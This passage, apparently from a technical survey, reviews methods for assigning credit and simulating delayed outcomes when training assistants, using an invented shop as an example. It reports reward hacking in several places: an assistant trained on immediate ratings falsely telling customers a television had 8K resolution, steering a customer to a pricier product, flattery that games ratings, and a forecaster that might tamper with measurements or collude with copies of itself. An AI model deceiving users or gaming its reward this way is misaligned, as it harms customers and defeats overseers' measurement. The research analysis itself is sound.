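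A value model can also look more informative than it is. After 256 tokens, the model ranked a randomly chosen correct attempt above an incorrect one 95.8 per cent of the time, mainly because it gave higher scores to attempts at easy problems. Between attempts at the same problem, its rankings were close to chance early on, then were right 60 per cent of the time at 1,024 tokens and 84 per cent at 4,096. When the researchers limited attempts to 1,024 tokens and trained on the value model's raw prediction, the share of problems solved in training rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, but accuracy on the validation tests, which allowed longer answers, fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent.

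The invented shop's value model might likewise learn to recognise customers who are easy to please. Subtracting the starting prediction removes the effect of whatever the opening message reveals about them. But if a customer shows their good temper only in the second turn, the assistant's reply may get the credit for it.

RFPO's threshold makes the prediction harder to exploit, but the result comes from one small model on problems with exact answers. The shop's value model would have to learn from far fewer and much noisier labels, and new kinds of flattery might pass its threshold.

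### Looking back over a finished attempt

A value model judges each step without knowing what comes next, but once an attempt is over, the developer can use everything that happened to judge the earlier steps. In RUDDER, an influential early method of this kind, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on finished episodes to predict the total reward, then rewarded each step by how much it changed the prediction. RUDDER moves the original reward to earlier steps, whereas potential-based shaping leaves it at the end. The total stays the same, so the best policy doesn't change. With a perfect redistribution, the expected future reward after each step is zero, so the learner only has to average the immediate rewards. The method improved scores on Atari games, especially those with delayed rewards.

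Researchers have since simplified the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes methods that learn a reward for each step by requiring the rewards to add up to the episode's total, and another method that divides the total equally among the steps.

Language models make another approach possible, because they can read the result and reconsider their own actions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization). The model first attempts a task several times. For each action in a successful attempt, the system adds the successful final state to the model's input and measures how probable the model now finds the action it took. Call this score $h_t$, averaged over the action's tokens so that long actions aren't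 penalised. The system divides it by the average score in the same attempt:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k}$$

The method limits extreme ratios and multiplies each ratio by the attempt's final reward, discounted for the number of steps remaining. It then standardises the result across the group of attempts and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first gets the most credit. A low hindsight score never counts against an action in a successful attempt, which protects useful steps that the model scores too low.

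Tan and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the model must find and buy a product matching a description. The table gives success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters. GiGPO, the strongest of the earlier methods, compares actions taken in the same situation across different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
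|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a value model | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

Rescoring the actions took about 8.3 per cent of training time, because the model only processes existing text, without generating any. On WebShop, the trained model needed about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. On ALFWorld, spreading credit to neighbouring steps raised the success rate to 96.9 per cent.

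The gain over GRPO is large, but the gain over GiGPO is within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues also took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports higher results for both methods with the same size of model, at 83.3 and 75.0 per cent for GRPO and 94.3 and 78.4 per cent for GiGPO. Its GRPO result on WebShop is higher than the HCAPO result. The set-ups may differ, so HCAPO could still be an improvement, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

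Huo and colleagues use the environment's responses to assign credit to each step. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You open" counts in its favour. The method also penalises a run of unproductive actions. It reached 96.0 per cent on ALFWorld and 78.9 per cent on WebShop, but it relies on standard responses that a shop's customers don't give.

HCAPO also relies on a questionable approximation. The theory behind it divides an action's hindsight probability by its probability before the result was known, so an action that was likely all along gets no extra credit. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability across the whole attempt. Suppose clicking "buy" has a probability of 0.95 with or without knowledge of the result, while a clever search has a probability of 0.2 without it and 0.6 with it. The original ratios would be 1 for the click and 3 for the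 search. If these were the only two actions, HCAPO's ratios would be 1.23 and 0.77, so the routine click would get more credit.

### Learning from written reflections

A model can also explain in words what went wrong, and *Self-Reflective Policy Optimization* (SRPO; Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns such explanations into a reward for every token. The model attempts a task, receives the result, and writes a short reflection, usually two to five points about what mattered and what to do differently. The same model then serves as the teacher, with the reflection placed before the original prompt.

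The model without the reflection makes a new attempt. For each token $a_t$ that it writes, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that wrote the attempt, and $s_t$ is the text up to that point. If a token has a probability of 0.2 without the reflection and 0.5 with it, its reward is +0.92. If the reflection lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is −1.39. The system subtracts the average reward and makes an ordinary policy update. Over time the model learns to act as though it had read the reflection, and no longer needs one when people use it.

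With Qwen3-8B, an open model, SRPO solved 73.3 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 68.0 per cent for GRPO. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than two problems. On WebShop, SRPO succeeded at 64.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 54.2 per cent when the model retried tasks without reflecting. SRPO also solved more tasks than Reflexion, in which a model writes reflections during use but its parameters don't change. The rates were 76.8 per cent against 71.2 per cent on ALFWorld, and 31.2 per cent against 26.8 per cent on the software repairs in SWE-Bench-Lite. Liu and colleagues estimate that SRPO needed about a quarter as much computation as GRPO.

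The researchers don't claim that their rewards identify which step caused the result. The outcome affects the rewards only through the reflection, so if the reflection is wrong about the cause, the token rewards will be too. GPT-4 rated 67 per cent of 500 sampled reflections on mathematics problems as useful. Of the unsuccessful ones, 42 per cent gave only generic advice and 35 per cent misdiagnosed the failure.

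Misdiagnosis would probably be more common for the invented shop than for proofs, because the error in a failed proof is somewhere in the text, while the reason a customer dislikes a coat may not appear in the conversation. If the coat arrived late, a model told only that the customer was unhappy might diagnose the problem as a failure to recommend a warmer one. The shop could reduce this problem by asking customers for a reason as well as a yes or no.

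### Forecasts scored against later forecasts

The same idea can work when predictions are weeks or months apart. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns models that optimise only for what the developer can score soon after they answer. Such a model may be able to forecast an event three months away but instead write a forecast that looks convincing to a grader. Forecasting systems trained on real events avoid this by scoring forecasts against what happened, but this requires waiting for each event or using past events.

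Redwood Research suggests asking the model to predict what it will predict at the next time step. The developer scores each forecast against the next one, and the last forecast against the actual outcome. Suppose the model gives a candidate a 55 per cent chance of winning in January, 65 per cent in February and 60 per cent in March, and the candidate wins in April. If the reward is the negative of the squared error, the rewards for the three forecasts are −0.01, −0.0025 and −0.16.

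This rewards honest forecasts at every step. As in FutureWorld, the last forecast gets the highest average reward if it is the honest probability. The forecast before it gets the highest average reward if it equals the average of the forecasts the model might make a month later. If new polls are equally likely to move the honest probability to 0.7 or 0.4, that average is 0.55, which is also the honest probability today. The same reasoning applies to each earlier forecast.

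Temporal-difference learning has a similar update rule, in which each prediction is the target for the one before. Redwood Research, however, is mainly trying to give a model that can already forecast a reason to do so. The developer therefore explains the scoring to the model, which has to believe that the developer will carry it out.

A consistent bias can build up along the chain. Suppose the model adds three percentage points of optimism to every forecast. The last forecast is then three points too high. The one before it is six points too high, because the model predicts the inflated figure and adds another three. The first of twelve forecasts is 36 points too high. Training should reduce this bias, because each forecast misses the next one in the same direction. A lack of knowledge about the election does less damage, because it affects the final forecast once and doesn't grow with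 each step.

The proposal also requires the developer to measure the result reliably and to control the rewards until the last step. If an AI system could tamper with the measurement, the model would earn more reward by forecasting the false reading. The forecast also mustn't affect the event much. A public forecast might influence an election, for example, and a model could then earn rewards for predictions it had helped to make true. This becomes harder to prevent if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

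The post also warns against using the forecasts as a target for training another model. A model trained to raise a forecast of some measured result may learn to tamper with the measurement. The forecaster might also cooperate with later copies of itself to make rewards easier to get, though the post says it is unclear how serious that risk is. The proposal reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works even when all its conditions hold.

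The invented shop could use a separate forecaster that estimates, on the day of purchase, what it will predict a week later, and so on until day thirty. That could help the shop spot a bad update early. But rewarding the assistant for raising those forecasts would again be training against a prediction, which the authors advise against.

### Tasks that end within a session

The experiments with HCAPO, SRPO and RFPO involve many steps but very little delay. Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode (one complete attempt at a task) from a session (one continuous period of interaction). In these experiments, each episode fits within one session. Huo and colleagues stop ALFWorld attempts after 50 steps and WebShop attempts after 30. WebShop scores a purchase by how well the product matches the request, so the result is available as soon as the model buys something, without anyone having to use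 the product.

The shop's episode ends thirty days after the conversation does. HCAPO can rescore the actions only once an attempt is known to have succeeded, and SRPO's reflection step requires a result, so neither could start until the customer's answer arrived. By then the conversation would be stale. RFPO can score attempts before the answer arrives, but only after its value model has been trained on real outcomes. At 2,000 answers a week, the shop would need more than five years to collect 560,000 labels.

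Better credit assignment could still help the shop learn more from each answer. It could train a value model on old conversations, use it to compute advantages when the answers arrive, and keep the final correction in the reward. It could also estimate the value of a state from sampled future turns, if it had a good enough simulation of its customers. In either case, it should test new versions on real answers held out of training. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step signals developers use to train agents and those they use to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An assistant that had learned to exploit errors in the value model would also do well in an evaluation based on that model.

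These methods also can't correct a badly chosen outcome. Suppose the shop records a 0 for every customer who doesn't buy anything, and in turn 4 the assistant sensibly suggests borrowing a tent for a single night's camping. An accurate value model would lower its prediction at that turn, and the assistant would learn to stop giving such advice.

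## Simulating the consequences before giving the reward

A shop can't test two different coat recommendations on the same customer and ask a month later which was better. With a simulated customer it can, because a computer can return the conversation to the same point and try another reply. The simulation produces either further messages or an account of how the purchase went, and a judge reads this before scoring the reply. A value model would instead reduce what comes next to a single number.

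### Foresight and hindsight

A rater who scores shopping advice right after a chat relies partly on a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influenced that forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before scoring the advice.

The assistant talks to a real or simulated customer, who then decides what to buy, if anything. A language model acting as a world model simulates the result of that decision, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, reads two conversations with their results and picks the one with the better service. As in ordinary preference training, these choices either train a reward model for PPO or update the assistant without one, through direct preference optimisation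 (DPO).

Let $s$ be the state of the world after the chat, including how warm the coat really is, and $z$ the customer's state of mind. $EU(s,z)$ is the total benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act as $z$ leads them to. The two ways of valuing a conversation are then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

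where $b$ is the customer's belief about the world and $P^W$ is the world model's. The assistant's words change $z$. Under foresight this changes both what the customer does and what they believe about the coat, so the assistant can raise the value by making them too optimistic. Under hindsight, $z$ affects only what the customer does.

In an invented example, a frank reply leads a customer to buy a thick coat, while a flattering reply leads them to buy the thin coat they already liked. The table shows the estimated chance that the customer will be happy after thirty days.

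| Source of the estimate | Frank reply, thick coat | Flattering reply, thin coat |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, straight after the chat | 70% | 90% |
| Accurate simulator | 70% | 30% |
| Simulator 20 points too optimistic about every coat | 90% | 50% |
| Simulator that overrates thin coats | 70% | 80% |
| Simulator that repeats the assistant's claims | 70% | 90% |

A simulator can therefore be inaccurate and still useful. The one that overrates every coat by the same amount gives the frank reply the same 40-point lead as the accurate one does. The last simulator is no better than asking the customer, and Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt to prevent this.

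They argue that the world model's errors are then independent of what the assistant said, so the assistant has no reason to distort anything. This claim is slightly too strong, because the reply still affects which coat the customer buys, even though the simulator that overrates thin coats doesn't receive the reply as input. Training would reward the assistant for persuading customers to buy thin coats, and exaggerating the coats' warmth is one way to do that. The errors are harmless only if they are about the same for every result the assistant could bring about.

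A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If later benefits count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, stopping after $N$ steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 9 for $N = 0$ and 0.38 for thirty days. The bound covers what the simulation leaves out, not what it gets wrong.

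### The marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. Each customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant could see a table with each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them.

The researchers scored each decision by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For each kind of advice, they trained on 10,000 preferences from Llama-3.1-70B, which played both the customer and the world model. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B as the assistant, trained with PPO. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

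| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, 70B world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, assistant's own 7B model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would have been better off buying nothing. It told them that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training with simulated hindsight made the average utility positive, and most of the gain remained even when the much weaker 7B model simulated the results. This supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very accurate, at least when the result is as simple as whether a product has a feature. The same pattern held for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

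In most experiments, hindsight also couldn't penalise the assistant for hiding a better product, because the customer learned only about the one they had bought. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant described the $950 one as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. In hindsight, the customer would learn that it had adjustable racks, but not that the $770 model did too. The harm was small, with a true utility of 0.81.

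### The study with 200 people

The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten others used a version trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave another rating, and buyers chose to keep or return the item.

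| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

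The differences in the later measures are large, and they come from people rather than simulated customers. But participants chose from pre-generated replies, so the study tested each model's replies in only ten scenarios. The study also took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or used a television for a month. "Hindsight" meant learning a fact that was already in the product table. A shop with a table like that could check the assistant's claims against it immediately, without simulating anything, so the best evidence for RLHS comes from a setting where developers need it least.

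The assistants were also small, and all the preferences used in training came from a language model. To check these preferences, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios. The model's preferences matched the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios are very few, so even if the true rate of agreement were 74 per cent, all ten would match about one time in twenty.

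### Simulating the rest of the conversation

RLHS simulates what happens after a conversation ends. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, simulate the next few turns, because a reply can look good by itself and still lead the conversation the wrong way. For each reply $m_j$ they sample several continuations with a simulated user, score every resulting conversation as a whole, and average the scores. They call this average the multiturn-aware reward:

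$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f_i \mid g)$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a possible continuation, $n$ is the number of samples, and $g$ is the user's goal, which the simulated user knows and the assistant doesn't. The score for a whole conversation is

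$$R^* = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

The task score might be whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalises long conversations. At $\lambda = 0.0005$, the setting for code and mathematics, it subtracts 0.5 for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. A language model judges how well the assistant engaged with the user.

In one case, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained assistant wrote one immediately, but it also removed common words such as "the", which the user hadn't asked for. The trained assistant asked which method the user preferred. Both replies scored zero when scored alone on the task, because the first contained a wrong program and the second contained no code. A helpfulness judge rated the wrong program higher because it looked more complete. The multiturn-aware reward was much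 higher for the question, because the continuations from it tended to end in working code.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They compared the result with the untrained model and with the same model instructed to ask questions.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | Similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
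| Writing code | Passed tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The researchers summarise this as an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent over the better of the two comparison models. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points, and the gain in mathematics is eight problems out of 200. The trained model also needed fewer tokens. Looking two or three turns ahead worked better than scoring the reply alone, and the researchers chose two to balance performance against cost.

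They then asked 201 people to write a short document with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. Users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the untrained one and finished 10.4 per cent sooner. Among users of the trained model, 56.9 per cent rated their document 9 or above out of 10, compared with 39.3 per cent for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model declined between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while those of the trained model kept rising. Some people complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

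This is good evidence that simulated turns can teach a model to ask useful questions, but participants rated their documents as soon as they finished them, so the result doesn't cover delays longer than a conversation. In the invented shop example, simulating two more turns could reveal that a customer hadn't mentioned their size, but not that the coat would be too thin in January. To find that out, the shop would have to continue the simulation through a purchase and the month after it, as RLHS does.

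### What the lookahead costs

Each simulated turn consists of a user's message and a reply. With $n$ samples of $w$ turns, scoring one reply requires $2nw$ generated messages and $n$ scores from the judge. Wu and colleagues used three samples of two turns, or 12 messages per reply. If the shop scored four possible replies at each of five turns in a conversation, it would generate 240 messages.

More samples make the score less noisy. In the last column of the table, each simulated conversation is assumed to end in a yes or a no with equal probability.

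| Samples | Turns ahead | Messages per scored reply | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 2 | 800 | 0.035 |

Three samples are too few to reliably distinguish a reply that works 60 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent of the time. This is tolerable in training because random errors average out over thousands of prompts, but taking more samples doesn't remove systematic errors.

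More recent work reduces the computation needed by limiting the lookahead or preparing it in advance. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DialogGRPO, which runs all its simulations before training begins. The method starts with a vague request, such as "recommend a laptop", and a list of the facts the user left out. A strong language model proposes several questions, a simulated user answers them, and each new set of known facts becomes a point in a stored map of possible conversations. Two conversations that uncover the same facts in a different order lead to the same point, so the system doesn't simulate the rest twice. A question's reward combines the number of facts it uncovers, up to a limit, with the average value of several stored paths that follow it.

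Zhang and colleagues examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Existing models asked about it in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases. After training, the researchers' model obtained missing information on more than 88 per cent of vague test requests without asking unnecessary questions about complete ones. A simulated user also answered the questions in that test. Another limit is that training can score only the questions already in the map, so a model can't discover a better one.

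*CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) adapts the multiturn-aware reward to conversations about research. It looks at most four turns ahead and adds scores for justification, logic and novelty to the general ones. When answers were equally long, a language-model judge preferred the resulting model 65.3 per cent of the time to one trained on the same conversations with the general reward. The general reward had made answers shorter but less well justified. Looking further ahead wouldn't have fixed that, because the general reward didn't score what researchers cared about. However, training with the new reward lowered Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on MINT, a test of solving problems over several turns, from 47 to 37 per cent.

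A simulator can also learn to provide the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates each turn, and the assistant trains on the average rating. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant trained this way did better than one trained on an outside judge's scores, and training took less computing. But the ratings are still immediate feedback, because the simulated user gives them during the chat. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead uses a trained simulator's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from these notes during training and doesn't need them afterwards.

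### How simulated users differ from real ones

All these methods depend on simulated people behaving enough like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service and similar tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, showed little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than the real people did. Assistants also completed more tasks with them.

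The reward may not reveal that a simulated user is unrealistic. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), some simulated users volunteered information that a real customer would have given only when asked. On tasks the assistant completed anyway, it asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls with these users, but received the same reward. Training on those conversations would teach it to investigate less. *UserProxyBench* didn't train any assistants, so it doesn't measure how much this matters in practice.

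In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants from the same 3-billion-parameter model, varying only the simulated user each one practised with. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then had 283 people compare the assistants.

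The assistant trained with the role-player earned more reward as training went on, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one. On WildBench, a test built from real requests, training with the role-player brought some improvement, and giving the role-player varied personalities brought more, but fine-tuning the simulator on real messages helped most. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator also improved results, but using a larger model as the role-player brought no clear gain.

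Suh and colleagues explain this by treating the user as the part of the environment that determines what follows each reply. A role-player responds predictably, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or code, where success depends mainly on getting the right answer.

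While these comparisons concern how people talk, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined how they decide. It used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen had a simulator write the customer's next message based on everything said so far. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

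Simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 13.5 per cent for simulated ones. The simulator made customers who were leaving seem undecided, though it didn't invent sales. Telling it that customers might be uninterested or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth of its original size, mostly by making eventual buyers too reluctant. The gap between buyers and non-buyers barely changed.

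The most serious problem for training is that the error depended on what the agent had just said. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. An assistant trained with these simulated customers would learn to pitch too often. This also weakens the case for RLHS, which simulates the customer's decision as well as its result. The world model can predict how a coat will perform without using the assistant's reply, but the simulated customer's decision to buy it depends on that reply.

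Chen's study is a single-author preprint about one unusual service, and it used a language model for labelling. The pattern held with a different simulator and with a different labelling model, so it is probably not specific to either. Training simulators on real conversations may reduce the error. *TRACER* (2026) runs each simulated conversation until the customer buys, drops out or reaches a turn limit, and rewards the simulator for following the same course as the real customer. But the assistant stays fixed while the simulator learns, so the simulator may be less accurate after training changes the assistant's behaviour.

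### When developers can rely on a simulation

A developer can simulate only consequences that follow from information the simulator has. The wholesaler's profits in SMB Bench followed from programmed rules, but nothing in the shop's records determines whether a mattress suits a particular customer's back. A language model will still write a convincing account of the customer's month, based on what people generally say about mattresses. The shop could improve the account by supplying past return rates for each product, but it would then be a prediction from old data, which can become less reliable when the assistant changes.

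The shop should therefore compare simulated results with real ones for the same purchases. The average error matters less than how the error varies with the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the shop has 2,000 real answers, 400 of them from conversations where the assistant praised the customer's choice.

| | Happy according to the simulator | Actually happy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With praise | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
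| Without praise | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| All conversations | 71% | 62% | 9 points |

The average error of nine points matters because the simulator favours praise by five points, although customers who received it were 15 points less likely to be happy. The margin of error for the 400 conversations is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The customers who received praise may have differed from those who didn't, and the shop could rule that out by choosing at random when to give praise.

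Researchers can make some of these comparisons before any outcome arrives. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses a language model to score how closely simulated users match the people in the original conversations. The model and a human preferred the same simulation 80.5 per cent of the time when two simulations differed by one point, and 97.4 per cent when they differed by at least three, so the model is better at detecting large errors than small ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares whole populations of real and simulated users. The shop could use this comparison to discover, for example, that its simulator never produces customers who stop replying.

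A simulator that passes these checks before training may still have flaws that the old assistant's replies never exposed, and the new assistant may learn to exploit them. An easy way to look for warning signs is to test the assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained with, as Suh and colleagues did. Their assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did well with role-players. The shop could keep one simulator out of training and stop when scores rise only with the others. Two simulators may share a flaw, especially if both come from similar language models, so the shop would still need fresh answers from real customers.

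The shop can also limit what the assistant can influence. Some advice changes the outcome, such as an instruction to wash a coat at 30 degrees, so the world model needs that information. The shop can give the world model a list of what the customer did, such as buying coat A and washing it at 30 degrees, and leave out the assistant's claim that the coat is warm.

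## Using scarce outcome data to choose among short-term rewards

At 2,000 answers a week, the invented shop has too few real outcomes to train its assistant on them alone. If each training step scored 64 replies, a week's answers would be enough for about 31 steps. But the same answers can help the shop determine which of two or three finished assistants leaves more customers happy, because that only requires comparing averages. A developer can train several assistants on plentiful early feedback, then use the scarce outcomes to choose among them.

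*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) turns this idea into a method called MultiScale Policy Learning. A lower-level policy writes replies or ranks products and gets feedback, such as a click, each time. An upper-level policy only chooses which lower-level policy each customer gets. It acts far less often, perhaps once a month for each customer, and learns from the delayed outcome.

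### Building a family of policies

One way to build the family is policy modification, in which the developer trains a single policy on early feedback and then adjusts it without further training. For a language model, the developer might change the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. A recommender might be adjusted to rank suspected clickbait lower. The shop could train its assistant on thumbs and then make three versions by instructing it to mention a product's drawbacks always, sometimes or only when asked. An adjusted version may get less early reward than the original and still do better a month later.

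In feedback modification, the developer changes the training reward instead. If there are several kinds of early feedback $r_1, \dots, r_k$, each set of weights $w$ defines a different reward:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, r_j(x,y)$$

The shop could combine thumbs ratings, predicted returns and a check against the product listing using different weights. Training a separate model for each set of weights would take a lot of compute, so Rastogi and colleagues include the weights in the model's input and vary them during training. A single model then learns to behave according to whichever weights it is given.

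For the upper-level choice, the developer assigns members of the family to users at random and records the outcomes. The upper policy $\pi$ then learns to maximise

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid u_i)}{p_i}\, Y_i$$

where $u_i$ is what the developer knows about user $i$, $a_i$ is the family member that user received, $p_i$ is the probability with which the developer assigned it, and $Y_i$ is the outcome. The fraction is an importance ratio, but with a single factor for the choice of member instead of one for every token. If the shop assigns three members with equal probability, no weight can exceed 3.

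The best version may differ between users. Suppose a frank version leaves 60 per cent of new customers and 50 per cent of regulars happy, while a brief version leaves 52 per cent of new customers and 58 per cent of regulars happy. With equal numbers of new and regular customers, either version alone would leave 55 per cent happy overall. A rule that gives each group the better version for that group would leave 59 per cent happy.

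### How much outcome data this saves

Rastogi and colleagues justify the method with a bound from learning theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between a policy's true average outcome and its measured average is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of outcomes. $P$ is a probability distribution over policies that the developer fixes before using those outcomes, and $Q$ is a distribution centred on the policy that is best in the long term. If early feedback has already moved $P$ close to $Q$, the developer needs fewer outcomes for the same precision.

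In the paper's numerical example, a policy has 50 parameters. It learns 49 of them well from early feedback and needs long-term outcomes to adjust only one, which saves about 98 per cent of the long-term samples. This figure follows almost directly from the set-up, because each parameter contributes a similar amount to the divergence and only one in fifty remains to be learned. It also leaves out the early samples. Ten of these arrive for every long-term one, and counting each as a tenth of a long-term sample reduces the saving to 88.2 per cent.

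The illustration assumes that the 49 values learned from early feedback are also right for the long term. If training on thumbs ratings makes an assistant flatter users, it may change a large share of the assistant's parameters, and training on outcomes would have to reverse those changes. Early training could then leave $P$ further from $Q$ than it was at the start.

Rastogi and colleagues also tested their method on a toy recommendation task with ten items. A standard reinforcement learning method that used only the long-term reward needed 10 to 62 times as many long-term samples to do as well. The task suited their method because the upper level had only eight settings to choose from.

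### Tests on simulated users

In their conversation experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The upper level chose whether to weight harmlessness at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2, or the reverse. A second Llama-2 model simulated the user, either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who valued accuracy. It scored each reply and generated the next question. After five turns, Llama-3-70B judged from the whole conversation whether that user would be satisfied.

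Optimising each reply separately made the whole conversation worse, because some replies that were acceptable individually became harmful over five turns. Each fixed weighting suited only one of the two users. The learned rule did best overall by matching the weighting to the user.

This shows that the method can learn such a rule, but the rule was easy. There were only two options and two kinds of user, and the description of the child practically stated which option to pick, so a developer could have written the rule by hand. Also, the "long-term" result came after only five turns, and a language model supplied it.

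A second experiment simulated an assistant that suggested what to eat. The early reward was relevance. The later reward represented weekly return visits and depended on both relevance and variety, which two groups of users valued differently. The candidates were six sampling temperatures. The lowest temperature gave the most relevant suggestions but a later reward of only 0.48. The best single temperature reached 0.77, and choosing a temperature for each user reached 0.86. Results varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the advantage of choosing for each user is uncertain.

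Rastogi and colleagues note that public datasets with real feedback on several timescales are scarce, and they report no live test. Their method also treats each decision as independent of earlier ones, so it can't represent a customer whose trust in the shop builds over a year.

### When every member is bad

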